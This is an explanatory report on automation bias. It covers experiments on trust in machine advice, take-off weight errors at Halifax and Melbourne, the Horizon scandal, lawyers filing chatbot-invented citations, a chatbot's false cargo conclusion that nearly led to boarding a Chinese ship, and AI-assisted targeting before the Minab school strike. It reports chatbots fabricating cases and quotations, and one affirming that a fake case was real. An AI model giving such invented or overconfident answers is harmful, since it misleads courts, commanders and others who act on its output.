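Other results are more encouraging. The law students who reviewed default judgments had the case files in front of them and caught most of their assistant's mistakes. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who consulted a language model on difficult questions did better than either people or the model did alone. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect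 that participants mostly gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise adopted the model's. That is a good strategy, but it doesn't require noticing any errors, and it becomes less useful as models become able to answer nearly everything their users can.

Over-reliance and under-reliance can occur in the same experiment and even in the same person. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, people rejected right answers from a system that was 90% accurate. Three blocks later, they accepted wrong answers from one that was never right, even though their trust had fallen a little. They hadn't become much better at telling which answers to accept.

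### Bad advice from a machine or from anyone

Zwaan and colleagues object that trials like the one with 44 AI-trained physicians show the effect of wrong information, whatever its source. A physician who gets a confident but wrong opinion from a senior colleague, or reads a mislabelled laboratory report, will presumably also make more mistakes. To call this automation bias, researchers need to show that people follow a machine more readily than they would follow another source that was equally wrong.

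The missing control group would get the same wrong advice in the same words, but attributed to a human colleague. Together with the groups that researchers already use, it would separate three effects. Suppose that physicians diagnose a set of cases with these (invented) results:

| Advice on the cases | Right diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Right, from a machine | 85% |
| None | 70% |
| Wrong, from a colleague | 50% |
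| Wrong, from a machine | 45% |

A trial that compares only the first and last groups finds a gap of 40 points. Of these, 15 come from the benefit of right advice and 20 from the harm that the same wrong advice does when a colleague gives it. Only the remaining five are due to the advice coming from a machine. The groups would also have to believe that the machine and the colleague were equally reliable. Otherwise people may follow the machine more often because they think, perhaps correctly, that it has the better record.

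Gaube and colleagues used a design close to this one in 2021. They gave 265 physicians chest X-rays to read, with advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist. People had written all of the advice. The radiologists among the participants rated it worse when they thought it came from an AI, but wrong advice lowered diagnostic accuracy whichever label it carried. That supports the objection, at least for X-rays and for attitudes to AI in 2021.

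Only half of the criticism applies to the trials by Morey and colleagues and by Jabbour and colleagues. Both measured people without AI, so they show that wrong advice does harm, but they cannot show that a machine's advice does more harm than a colleague's.

The source of bad advice matters for choosing a remedy, even though it makes no difference to a patient who gets the wrong treatment. If people follow any confident advice, warnings about AI in particular address the wrong problem, which might be one reason why 20 hours of training did not protect the physicians. (The same team later tried nudges instead, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which belongs with the safeguards.) *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* points out that nobody can regulate the advice that physicians give one another, but designers can change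 how a machine presents its advice and how uncertain it appears.

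## What has happened when wrong calculations went unchecked?

Accepting wrong outputs at work has led to deaths and imprisonment, whereas nobody came to harm in the experiments described so far. Two well-documented cases are a series of take-off accidents and the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system. The take-off programs correctly applied fixed rules to a wrong weight, and Horizon was a faulty bookkeeping program, so neither case involved modern AI.

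### What the take-off program does

Before take-off, an airline crew enters the aircraft's weight into a performance program, often on a laptop, along with details such as the runway, wind, temperature and flap setting. The program returns an engine thrust setting and three speeds. V1 is the last speed at which the crew can decide to stop. VR is the speed at which the pilot raises the nose, known as rotation, and V2 is the speed needed to climb away safely.

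Weight affects all of these. For a given wing setting and angle, lift grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft that is 50% heavier needs about 22% more speed to fly. It also accelerates more slowly, so it needs more runway. A pilot can work out the figures from the manual's graphs and tables, but that takes a long time.

Experience is little help to pilots in judging calculated take-off speeds. *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2011) explains that crews fly at such different weights that a wrong set of speeds may look normal. They also often use less than full thrust to spare the engines, so acceleration varies from one take-off to the next. Nothing in the cockpit showed the pilots how fast the aircraft should be accelerating, so they could judge it only by feel.

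### Halifax, 2004

On 14 October 2004, a Boeing 747 freighter operating as MK Airlines Flight 1602 flew from Bradley airport in Connecticut to Halifax, Canada, where it took on seafood and fuel for a flight to Spain. It then weighed about 354 tonnes, up from about 240 tonnes when it left Bradley.

The crash destroyed the cockpit voice recording, so the Transportation Safety Board of Canada had to infer much of what the crew did. Its report, *Reduced Power at Take-off and Collision with Terrain*, concludes that the crew probably used the Bradley weight to calculate the take-off.

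| | Correct for Halifax | Using the Bradley weight | Flight recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed for raising the nose | 162 knots | 129 knots | 130 knots |
| Thrust setting (engine pressure ratio) | 1.60 | 1.30 | 1.30 to 1.33 |

They also considered whether someone had typed 253 tonnes for 353, or had used the landing weight or the weight without fuel. Each of these mistakes would have given a higher rotation speed than the recorder showed.

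The most likely cause was a feature of the laptop program, which had one page for performance and another for weight and balance. Whenever a user returned from the weight page to the performance page, the program replaced the planned weight with the figure from the weight page without alerting the user. A user who typed 353, opened the weight page and then returned would find 240 in its place. The airline's 46-page manual mentioned this twice. A shorter notice mentioned it in the instructions for loadmasters, who supervise the cargo, but not in those for pilots. Most of the airline's crews had taught themselves to use the program.

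Several checks should have caught the error. The program displayed a warning if the weight was too high for the chosen thrust rating. The true weight would have triggered it, but the incorrect figure of 240 tonnes did not, because that is an ordinary weight for a 747.

The crew then copied the results onto a card by hand, probably beside the correct planned weight of 353 tonnes. The program could print a card showing the weight it had used, and that weight would not have matched the load sheet. The airline had considered using printed cards but chose to keep its handwritten ones.

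The captain was supposed to repeat the calculation himself, but the TSB thought it most likely that nobody checked it independently. The captain wasn't comfortable with computers and tended to trust colleagues to do their jobs.

The airline also required a gross-error check, in which pilots looked up approximate speeds for their weight on a separate chart. For 350 tonnes, the chart gave 160 knots for rotation, about 30 knots more than the crew used. The TSB found that the pilots had not carried out this check as required. After they set the markers on their speed dials, later checks only compared the markers with the card, which had the same error.

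At nearly four in the morning, the flight crew had been on duty for almost 19 hours. Crews at this airline called for "max" thrust on every take-off, even when they meant to use less, so nobody could tell from the call that the thrust was too low. About 50 seconds after the crew advanced the thrust levers, the pilot began to raise the nose. The tail scraped along the runway, and the crew added power with only about 600 feet of runway left. The aircraft left the ground beyond the end of the runway, hit an earth bank that supported an antenna, lost its tail and crashed, killing all seven people on board.

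The gross-error check would probably have saved the crew if they had looked up the right weight. Two years earlier, another MK Airlines crew at Sapporo in Japan had written 258 tonnes instead of 358. They set their check speeds from the same wrong weight, so the check didn't reveal the mistake. That crew did feel the slow acceleration, and stopped at 30 or 40 knots.

### Melbourne, 2009

On the night of 20 March 2009, Emirates Flight 407, an Airbus A340 with 275 people on board, was preparing to leave Melbourne for Dubai. The flight computer gave the aircraft's weight as 361.9 tonnes. The first officer meant to add a tonne for late changes and enter 362.9 into a laptop, but typed 262.9. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced what happened at each later check.

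| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| The captain reviews the laptop's figures | The cockpit was busy, and he missed the wrong weight |
| The pilots compare the weights in the laptop and the flight computer aloud | They left this out, probably because of distractions, including a call to air traffic control |
| They compare the speeds in the flight computer with those on the flight plan | The speeds matched, because both sets came from the laptop |
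| The first officer reads out the weights from the flight computer and the flight plan | He read 361.9, then 326.9, took the second for a copying slip and changed it to 362.9 |
| They compare a reference speed calculated by each machine | The figures were 265 and 225 knots, when they should have been within 2 knots; the captain accepted them |

The captain may have missed the 40-knot difference because both numbers ended in 5. The first officer's correction is more troubling, because he noticed an error and changed the written number without correcting the calculation. He expected the number to be 362.9, so a slip of the pen was a reasonable explanation.

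The flight was running several minutes early, so time pressure can't explain these failures. The flight computer already had the correct weight, but the procedure relied on two people to compare it with the laptop's figure, which a simple program could have done reliably.

When the first officer tried to raise the nose, the aircraft responded sluggishly and its tail struck the runway. The captain selected full thrust, and three seconds later the aircraft left the ground beyond the end of the runway. It hit a light and several antennae. The crew climbed, dumped fuel over the bay and landed safely.

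### Has the problem gone away?

After Melbourne, the ATSB searched for similar cases from January 1989 to June 2009 and found 20 outside Australia and 11 within it. It noted that the real number may be higher, because the study covered only reported or investigated events. Of the contributing factors in the foreign cases, 39% were crew actions, such as poor checking, 31% were missing or inadequate safeguards, including badly designed procedures and automation, and 27% were conditions such as distraction and inexperience. The mistakes took many forms and involved various airlines and aircraft types.

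The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Take-off performance parameters and position errors* (2025) is a larger and more recent collection. It covers 118 investigated events worldwide between 1998 and 2023, including 18 accidents, five of them fatal, with 283 deaths. The total includes aircraft that started from the wrong runway or the wrong part of it, and aircraft with badly distributed loads. Errors in entering the take-off weight account for 31 of the events and 11 of the accidents, but only one of the five fatal accidents, the one at Halifax, which killed seven people. All 283 deaths occurred between 2000 and 2006.

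This kind of error has caused many accidents but, so far, few deaths. EASA attributes some of the escapes to luck and says an engine failure during one of these take-offs could have been catastrophic. It also says bulletins, training and better procedures have not significantly changed the trend. Its yearly counts aren't adjusted for the number of flights, so they don't show whether the risk per take-off has risen or fallen.

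In July 2026, the UK Civil Aviation Authority issued a safety notice, *Take-off Performance*, because crews around the world were still attempting take-offs with incorrect data, with the wrong thrust or from the wrong runway. It described the rate as low but the potential consequences as severe.

### Twenty years of waiting for a warning

In 2006, Canada's Transportation Safety Board (TSB) asked for a system that would warn crews in time if a take-off was going badly. Canada's transport ministry agreed this would be useful but said it could not require equipment that did not exist. It set up a project team in 2007, but work stopped two years later for lack of money. For most of the following years, the TSB rated the ministry's response unsatisfactory.

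In March 2026, the TSB (2026) closed the file with the rating "Satisfactory in Part". It judged that better calculation tools and procedures had reduced the risk to a low level but not removed it, and that the ministry was unlikely to make further progress. By then, recommendations from the AAIB, Britain's air accident investigators, had led to a joint European and American group that is writing a technical standard. The minutes of one of the group's meetings, RTCA's *Takeoff Performance Monitoring System Strategy* (2026), show that it was still drafting the standard in January 2026 and aimed to publish it in September.

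EASA proposed in July 2025 to make warnings compulsory on new designs of large aeroplane and on some existing designs still in production. It considers the technology mature and says that it has already certified several systems, whereas the TSB writes of the absence of a certified one. They may partly mean different things. EASA includes systems that check the entered figures, or the aircraft's position, before take-off. The TSB had asked for one that detects poor performance during take-off. (That can't be the whole explanation, because French investigators were already citing an Airbus system of the second kind in 2018.)

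False alarms are a serious obstacle. An Airbus analysis recorded in RTCA's *Takeoff Performance Monitoring System Strategy Meeting Minutes* (2026) suggested that one strict design could give nuisance alerts on about 15% of real operations. If one take-off in 100,000 had a dangerous error, crews would get about 15,000 false alerts for every real one. They would soon learn to ignore the alerts, or would abandon sound take-offs at high speed, which is itself dangerous. More false alarms are acceptable in a system that compares two weights while the aircraft is still parked, because the crew has time to check. Such a system would have caught the error at Melbourne, but it would miss an error in which the same wrong weight had gone into both machines.

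### Horizon

The Post Office began installing Horizon, which the computer company Fujitsu supplied, in its branches in 1999. Most branches belonged to sub-postmasters, self-employed people who ran them under contract, often inside a shop. They entered each transaction, and Horizon calculated how much cash the branch should hold:

expected cash = opening cash + cash received − cash paid out

The sub-postmaster then counted the money. If the total was less than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall, and the Post Office normally demanded that the sub-postmaster pay the difference.

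A shortfall can mean that someone has taken money or made a mistake at the counter, or that the expected figure is wrong. In 2015, a sub-postmistress at Dalmellington in Scotland was recording a transfer of £8,000 to a smaller branch. The screen didn't respond, so she kept pressing Enter, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. Her accounts showed a transfer of £32,000 instead of £8,000, which left them £24,000 short even though no money was missing.

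She could see what had happened because the same amount appeared again and again. Most sub-postmasters had far less evidence. They could print lists of their own transactions, but they had no access to the program, its error records or the list of known faults. Fujitsu staff could also change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Post Office could ask Fujitsu for detailed audit records, but it failed to do so in many prosecutions.

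A wrong balance could also push a sub-postmaster into false accounting, which is a real offence. Someone who could neither explain a shortfall nor pay it might keep the branch open by declaring that the cash was there. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, saw a shortfall of about £2,000 double while she followed the helpline's instructions. The Post Office later charged her with stealing about £36,000, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. It dropped the theft charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting.

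Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of those cases, as English law allowed.

### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who wanted to use a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought the rule impractical, and Parliament repealed it while the Post Office was installing Horizon in its branches. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A defendant who produced such evidence could make the prosecution prove that the machine was reliable.

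Sub-postmasters had to find signs of a fault in a system that only the Post Office and Fujitsu could inspect. That requirement is fair for defendants who have access to the machine, which the sub-postmasters lacked.

The presumption also invites an error about probability. A court needs to know how likely it is that a particular shortfall is genuine, and the system's general reliability doesn't establish that. Suppose, using invented figures, that 12,000 branches each balance their accounts once a month, and the software creates a false shortfall in one balance in 2,000. That makes 72 false shortfalls a year from 144,000 balances. If theft causes another 36, two out of three shortfalls involve no crime, even though the software is right 99.95% of the time.

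In December 2019, after 555 claimants sued the Post Office, the High Court ruled that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its faults could create shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Hamilton's, and found that the Post Office had failed to investigate and to disclose evidence. Legislation in 2024 quashed most of the rest.

Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. It covers the harm and the compensation, and leaves wider responsibility to a later volume. He found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. He also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon system could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that the system's data was always accurate.

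Reform of the presumption has moved more slowly. The Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence from January to April 2025, but this did not itself change the law. Restoring the old rule would be awkward because nearly every trial now includes computer evidence, and prosecutors can't bring in an expert to vouch for every phone record. The barrister Paul Marshall and several computer scientists have proposed a compromise. Whoever relies on a system would first have to disclose its known faults, error logs and security record, and would have to prove it reliable only if these gave reason for doubt. This seems better because it puts the burden on the party that holds the information. It would not help much if that party concealed what it knew, so courts would also need to enforce disclosure.

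### Who takes the blame?

The crash at Halifax exposed the laptop's error within a minute, too late to save the crew. Nobody could dispute that the speeds had been wrong, and the flight recorders provided evidence that did not depend on the laptop. Four weeks later, Boeing warned every user of the program that it could overwrite the planned weight. No comparable event exposed a false shortfall in Horizon. A shortfall looked the same whether someone had stolen the cash or it had never existed, and Hamilton waited 13 years for a court to quash her conviction.

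In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system may take the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, and that this protects the system and its makers. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them with little practice at flying by hand.

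Her idea only partly fits the take-off accidents. The pilots had control over some of what went wrong. The Emirates first officer mistyped the weight, and he and the captain missed or skipped checks that could have exposed the error. But they had no instrument that showed the take-off was failing. According to press reports, Emirates asked both pilots to resign, and they did. The official investigators, the ATSB and the TSB, don't apportion blame, and at Halifax the TSB also examined the software, the training, the working hours and the regulator. But after Halifax, Boeing urged airlines to train their crews on the overwriting feature, which left the crews responsible for guarding against it.

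Horizon fits the crumple zone metaphor better, because the sub-postmasters had almost no control over the faults and took nearly all the blame. In one respect it is worse than the metaphor suggests, because a crumple zone absorbs the force of a real crash, whereas many sub-postmasters went to court over losses that had never happened. The Post Office also chose to prosecute, case after case, while it held information that could have cleared people, so the blame did not simply fall on whoever was closest.

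Blame also affected what each organisation could learn. The TSB compared Halifax with earlier accidents and found a pattern that no single crew could have seen. The Post Office had reports of unexplained shortfalls from all over the country, but it blamed each one on the person at the counter. Helpline staff told many sub-postmasters that nobody else was having trouble.

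## What has happened when wrong retrieved information went unchecked?

Sub-postmasters had no way to check the cash figure that Horizon gave them. A fact should be easier to check because it has a source that someone can look up, but people have still acted on false or outdated information from machines. Lawyers have cited judgments that don't exist, US forces nearly boarded a ship because of a false claim about its cargo, and a US missile apparently hit a school that a military database still listed as part of a naval base. Only the database entry was retrieved information in the strict sense, an old record that a machine reproduced accurately. The judgments and the cargo claim were chatbots' inferences that the people using them took for retrieved facts.

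### Court cases that never existed

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York over a knee injury from a serving cart. In March 2023 his lawyers filed a brief citing earlier cases in his favour. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had found the cases with ChatGPT. Judge P. Kevin Castel recounted what followed in his ruling of June 2023. Avianca's lawyers replied that they couldn't find several of the cases, and the court asked for copies. Schwartz got the texts from ChatGPT, and the firm filed them. He had also asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the answer was yes. Six of the cases did not exist. Both of Schwartz's checks relied on the program that had invented the cases, so neither was independent. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

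Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis, keeps a database of court decisions about invented citations and other false content from AI. He had found 2,334 cases by late November 2026, Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). He logged 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace the fourth quarter would end at about 200, though late referrals could raise the figure. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models, and doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate UK count that includes suspected cases. He reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that it reached 100 in October.

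The falling count may partly reflect a change in the kind of error. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) reports that when Charlotin had about 1,800 cases, roughly 1,500 involved invented case law, 750 misrepresented case law and 500 contained false quotations, with some cases in more than one group. If better models cite real cases that don't support the argument instead of inventing cases, fewer people will notice the error.

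The penalties vary. In a federal case in Louisiana, a lawyer used the chatbot Claude to write a brief. After a law clerk caught invented quotations in the first draft, he asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. In May 2026 the judge, Jerry Edwards Jr., found seven other quotations that either did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them. The lawyer was fined $1,000 and had to take a three-hour course on using AI, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, another judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Large firms have made the same mistake. Sullivan & Cromwell, a Wall Street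 firm, apologised to a federal judge in April 2026 for about three dozen errors, some of them clerical.

These citations still get through, though anyone can look one up in a minute or two, partly because they look right. Charlotin points out that citations always follow the same format, which makes them easy for a program to imitate, and that no lawyer knows every past case. So a gross-error check is useless here, because an invented case like *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, cited in Mata's brief, looks like any other.

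Checking a brief's citations can also take a full day. If a brief cites 30 cases, confirming that they all exist takes about an hour. Reading each for 15 minutes to see whether it supports the argument takes the rest of the day, and that is much of the work the lawyer hoped to avoid by using a chatbot. At $300 an hour, a day of checking costs about $2,400. A $1,000 fine would be cheaper even if the judge were certain to notice the error, so fines of that size give lawyers little reason to check. The damage to their reputation is a stronger reason. Charlotin says that a lawyer's credibility ends up "in tatters", although some still win because they were right on the merits.

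### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because they believed it carried components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN broke the story on 18 September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), citing four unnamed sources. Other news organisations relied on CNN's report, so their stories don't independently confirm it.

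According to CNN's account, as relayed by Hindustan Times, an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about information on the ship's cargo manifest that came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public material with secret signals intelligence and reached a false conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write the findings up as a standard intelligence report, which circulated in the military, and officials treated it as ordinary intelligence. Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board and that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely and found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They then called off the operation.

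CNN could not determine what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The difference may be small, as a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick" (quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that CNN's report doesn't explain exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how the officials discovered the error. It is also unclear which checks the report went through and whether the analyst knew that the chatbot's interpretation was wrong, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*.

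The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. An official told The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". One of CNN's sources claimed the false report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have responded.

### How a standard format hides the source

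Nobody has published the analyst's report, so its wording is unknown. An invented example shows what rewriting can do to a claim:

| Stage | Text | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo manifest | "Aluminium tubes, 400" | The entry, against the shipping documents |
| Chatbot's answer | "Tubes like these can be used in centrifuges, so the cargo may be meant for a nuclear programme" | Whether the tubes suit that use, and whether the conclusion follows |
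| Standard report | "The vessel is carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme" | Nothing, without going back to the analyst |

The last step turns "may be" into "is", leaves out the manifest entry, and no longer shows that a chatbot connected the tubes with a weapon. A commander who saw the first two rows might ask an engineer about the tubes. One who sees only the third has to decide whether to trust military intelligence in general. (In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, an AI's explanation was a poor substitute for the source. On CNN's account, the commanders may not have had even an explanation.)

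The format also gives the claim unearned authority. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes the standard report as a document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. That habit is reasonable as long as writing such a report takes a trained person who has weighed the evidence. Once a program can produce one in seconds, the format no longer shows that anyone has weighed the evidence.

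Repeating a claim can also make one source look like several. If a second office had repeated the cargo claim in its own report, the commanders would have seen two matching reports based on the same chatbot answer. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting. It is a common-cause error that is hard to detect when neither report gives the claim's original source.

Keating thinks the incident looks like a textbook example of automation bias. The analyst may have shown that bias, but the commanders apparently didn't know that a machine had produced the claim, so they could not have favoured it for that reason. They were like the physicians in the earlier invented example who got wrong advice from a colleague. Training the commanders to distrust AI would not have helped unless they had learned from the report that AI was involved.

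### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A UN mission reported 157 deaths. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty established from satellite images that the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026).

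The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported in September that the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility. Most of what is known about how the school became a target comes from anonymous sources. Several news organisations have cited such sources in reporting that the information on the target was out of date.

Two sources told Reuters in March that the US may have hit an Iranian girls' school after using old targeting data, according to The Straits Times' *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*. The Los Angeles Times later reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool wasn't linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI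 to pick thousands of targets*, people reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

In July, CNN reported that the targeting systems had displayed warnings that some records were old and needed review. Three sources said that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two said that the commanders did so to save time, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. Aydogan (2026) explains in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first and had not reached every fixed site before the war began. That order makes sense if fixed sites keep the same use, but this building's use had changed.

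Military rules also provide for target vetting, a separate check of the intelligence behind a target, but it is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It remains unclear whether anyone carried out the vetting.

### What part did Maven play?

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon, collects satellite images, drone feeds and other intelligence in one place and helps staff choose targets. It cross-references public information with military databases to identify possible targets (Defense One, 2026). Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the war, helping the US hit more than 1,000 targets. Anthropic's Claude model, embedded in Maven, ranked targets by importance.

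In September Bloomberg reported, citing people involved in the unpublished inquiry, that US Central Command, which ran the operation, had relied too heavily on systems such as Maven. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the original data or for gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software alone had caused the error, according to Fakti.bg's *САЩ ползвали ИИ при удара със 175 убити по училището в Минаб* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of Bloomberg's story. Former military officials had told Semafor in March that people, not AI, were to blame, because people had maintained the stale data that went into Maven.

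The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that published reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his opinion rather than a finding.

Palantir and Bloomberg's sources could both be right. A system can pass on, unchanged, a wrong record that people failed to correct, and it can also supply targets faster than people check them. Maven would contribute to the second problem even if the software worked perfectly, but that problem also depends on how many people the military assigns to checking. If comparing one record with recent images takes half an hour, checking a thousand targets would take 500 hours, or one working day for 63 analysts. That is a lot of people, but not an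 impossible number for a war that commanders had time to plan. Bloomberg's sources said that the decision to launch such a large attack left less time to settle the targets.

In changes reported in September, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. Palantir also added tools that recheck the underlying intelligence for discrepancies before Maven makes a recommendation. A tool that compared the target list with public maps might well have flagged the school. But if CNN's sources are right, commanders already had warnings about old records and went ahead. Another warning would help only if someone had to resolve it before the strike could proceed.

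### When was a check possible?

| Case | What someone had to look up | Effort | Last chance before harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | The cited judgment | A minute or two to see whether it exists, longer to read it | Before the judge relies on it, often weeks after filing |
| Chinese ship | The cargo data behind the chatbot's conclusion | Unknown; officials did it shortly before the operation | Before the boarding |
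| Minab | Recent satellite images or the school's website | Probably minutes to hours for one site | Before the missile struck |

None of these cases would have taken too much effort to check. They differ more in who had a reason to check and whether that person had the source. In court, the other side wants to find mistakes and can read the same law reports. That is how Avianca's lawyers found the invented cases, which Mata's own lawyers had failed to check. But this safeguard can also fail. Blaze News describes a 2025 case in Mississippi in which both sides cited cases that didn't exist, and the judge cancelled the trial.

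The other side does not get to review a military target list before it is used. The people at the school could have corrected the record at once, but they could not have known it existed. The analyst in 2019 knew the site had changed but recorded this where the people choosing targets would not look. A correction would have taken almost no effort for several years, but by the first morning of the war a thousand other targets also needed attention.

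The ship case falls between the two. The analyst had the manifest data and the chatbot's answer side by side, so checking should have been easiest then. Once the report was circulating, an official who doubted it had to start by working out how it had been produced. The delay wasted preparation time and perhaps added some risk, but no one died, because boarding a ship takes long enough that it could be called off.

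### Did people make these mistakes before AI?

In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners mistook the building for a Yugoslav military supply office. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the databases for catching such mistakes still listed the embassy at its old address. An officer had doubted the target, but the strike went ahead. In 2002 US intelligence agencies told policymakers that aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were for nuclear centrifuges. Experts at the Department of Energy disagreed, and the tubes turned out to be for rockets.

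A later strike, in Kabul in August 2021, killed an aid worker and nine others, including seven children. Just Security's *Questions to Investigate U.S. Drone Strike in Kabul* recounts that Central Command at first said it was confident it had hit its target. The Pentagon later admitted the mistake. Some of the target data the US used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, so the weakness behind Minab is much older than Maven.

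Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on. That is plausible and fits the ship story, but one incident can't show that such errors have become more common. CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before but gave no number, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

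Even a lower error rate could leave more errors in total:

errors that get through = outputs × error rate × share that nobody catches

Suppose, with invented figures, that staff used to propose 100 targets a day, 1% were wrong, and reviewers caught half of the errors. On average, one wrong target got through every two days. If a machine proposes 1,000 a day and only 0.5% are wrong, but hurried reviewers catch one error in five, then an average of four get through every day. A fair comparison needs the number of targets proposed, the error rate and the share of errors caught, both before and after the machine was introduced. Counts of known incidents don't provide these figures.

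The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons why Charlotin's database misses cases: many invented citations go unnoticed, judges don't mention all the ones that are noticed, and most US decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. The count could also rise because judges have started looking. Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers now write with AI, so a falling count could mean a small or a very large improvement per brief.

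Researchers could settle much of this for court filings by drawing 1,000 briefs at random from 2019 and another 1,000 from 2026, and looking up every citation. At 30 citations a brief and two minutes each, that would take 2,000 hours, though software could do much of the work. The 2019 figure for wholly invented cases would presumably be close to zero. It would be more useful to compare how often briefs misquote cases or cite real ones that don't support the argument, because lawyers have always made these errors and nobody has measured how often. Checking for them would take longer, because someone has to read the cases.

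Military errors are harder to count. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early uses of military AI in Somalia had reduced harm, and reported that civilian harm rose when the US introduced it. A before-and-after comparison like this has to separate the software's effect from those of other changes, such as the Trump administration's looser rules for strikes in Somalia from 2017. To measure errors in intelligence reports, auditors would need to trace a random sample back to the original evidence and compare the reports that AI helped to write with the rest. They could do that only if each report recorded whether AI had been involved. According to CNN, officials preparing to board the ship had to find that out for themselves.

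## Which safeguards help people catch machine errors?

A label saying that AI had helped write the cargo report would have given officials a reason to check it, but wouldn't have told them whether the claim was true. Many safeguards similarly make people more suspicious of every output, right or wrong. A safeguard that works in an experiment where the machine is wrong a quarter of the time may therefore do harm at work, where the machine is usually wrong much less often.

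### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

People who see the machine's answer first may look only for reasons to agree with it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of making people think first. One group answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answers. A second group had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button.

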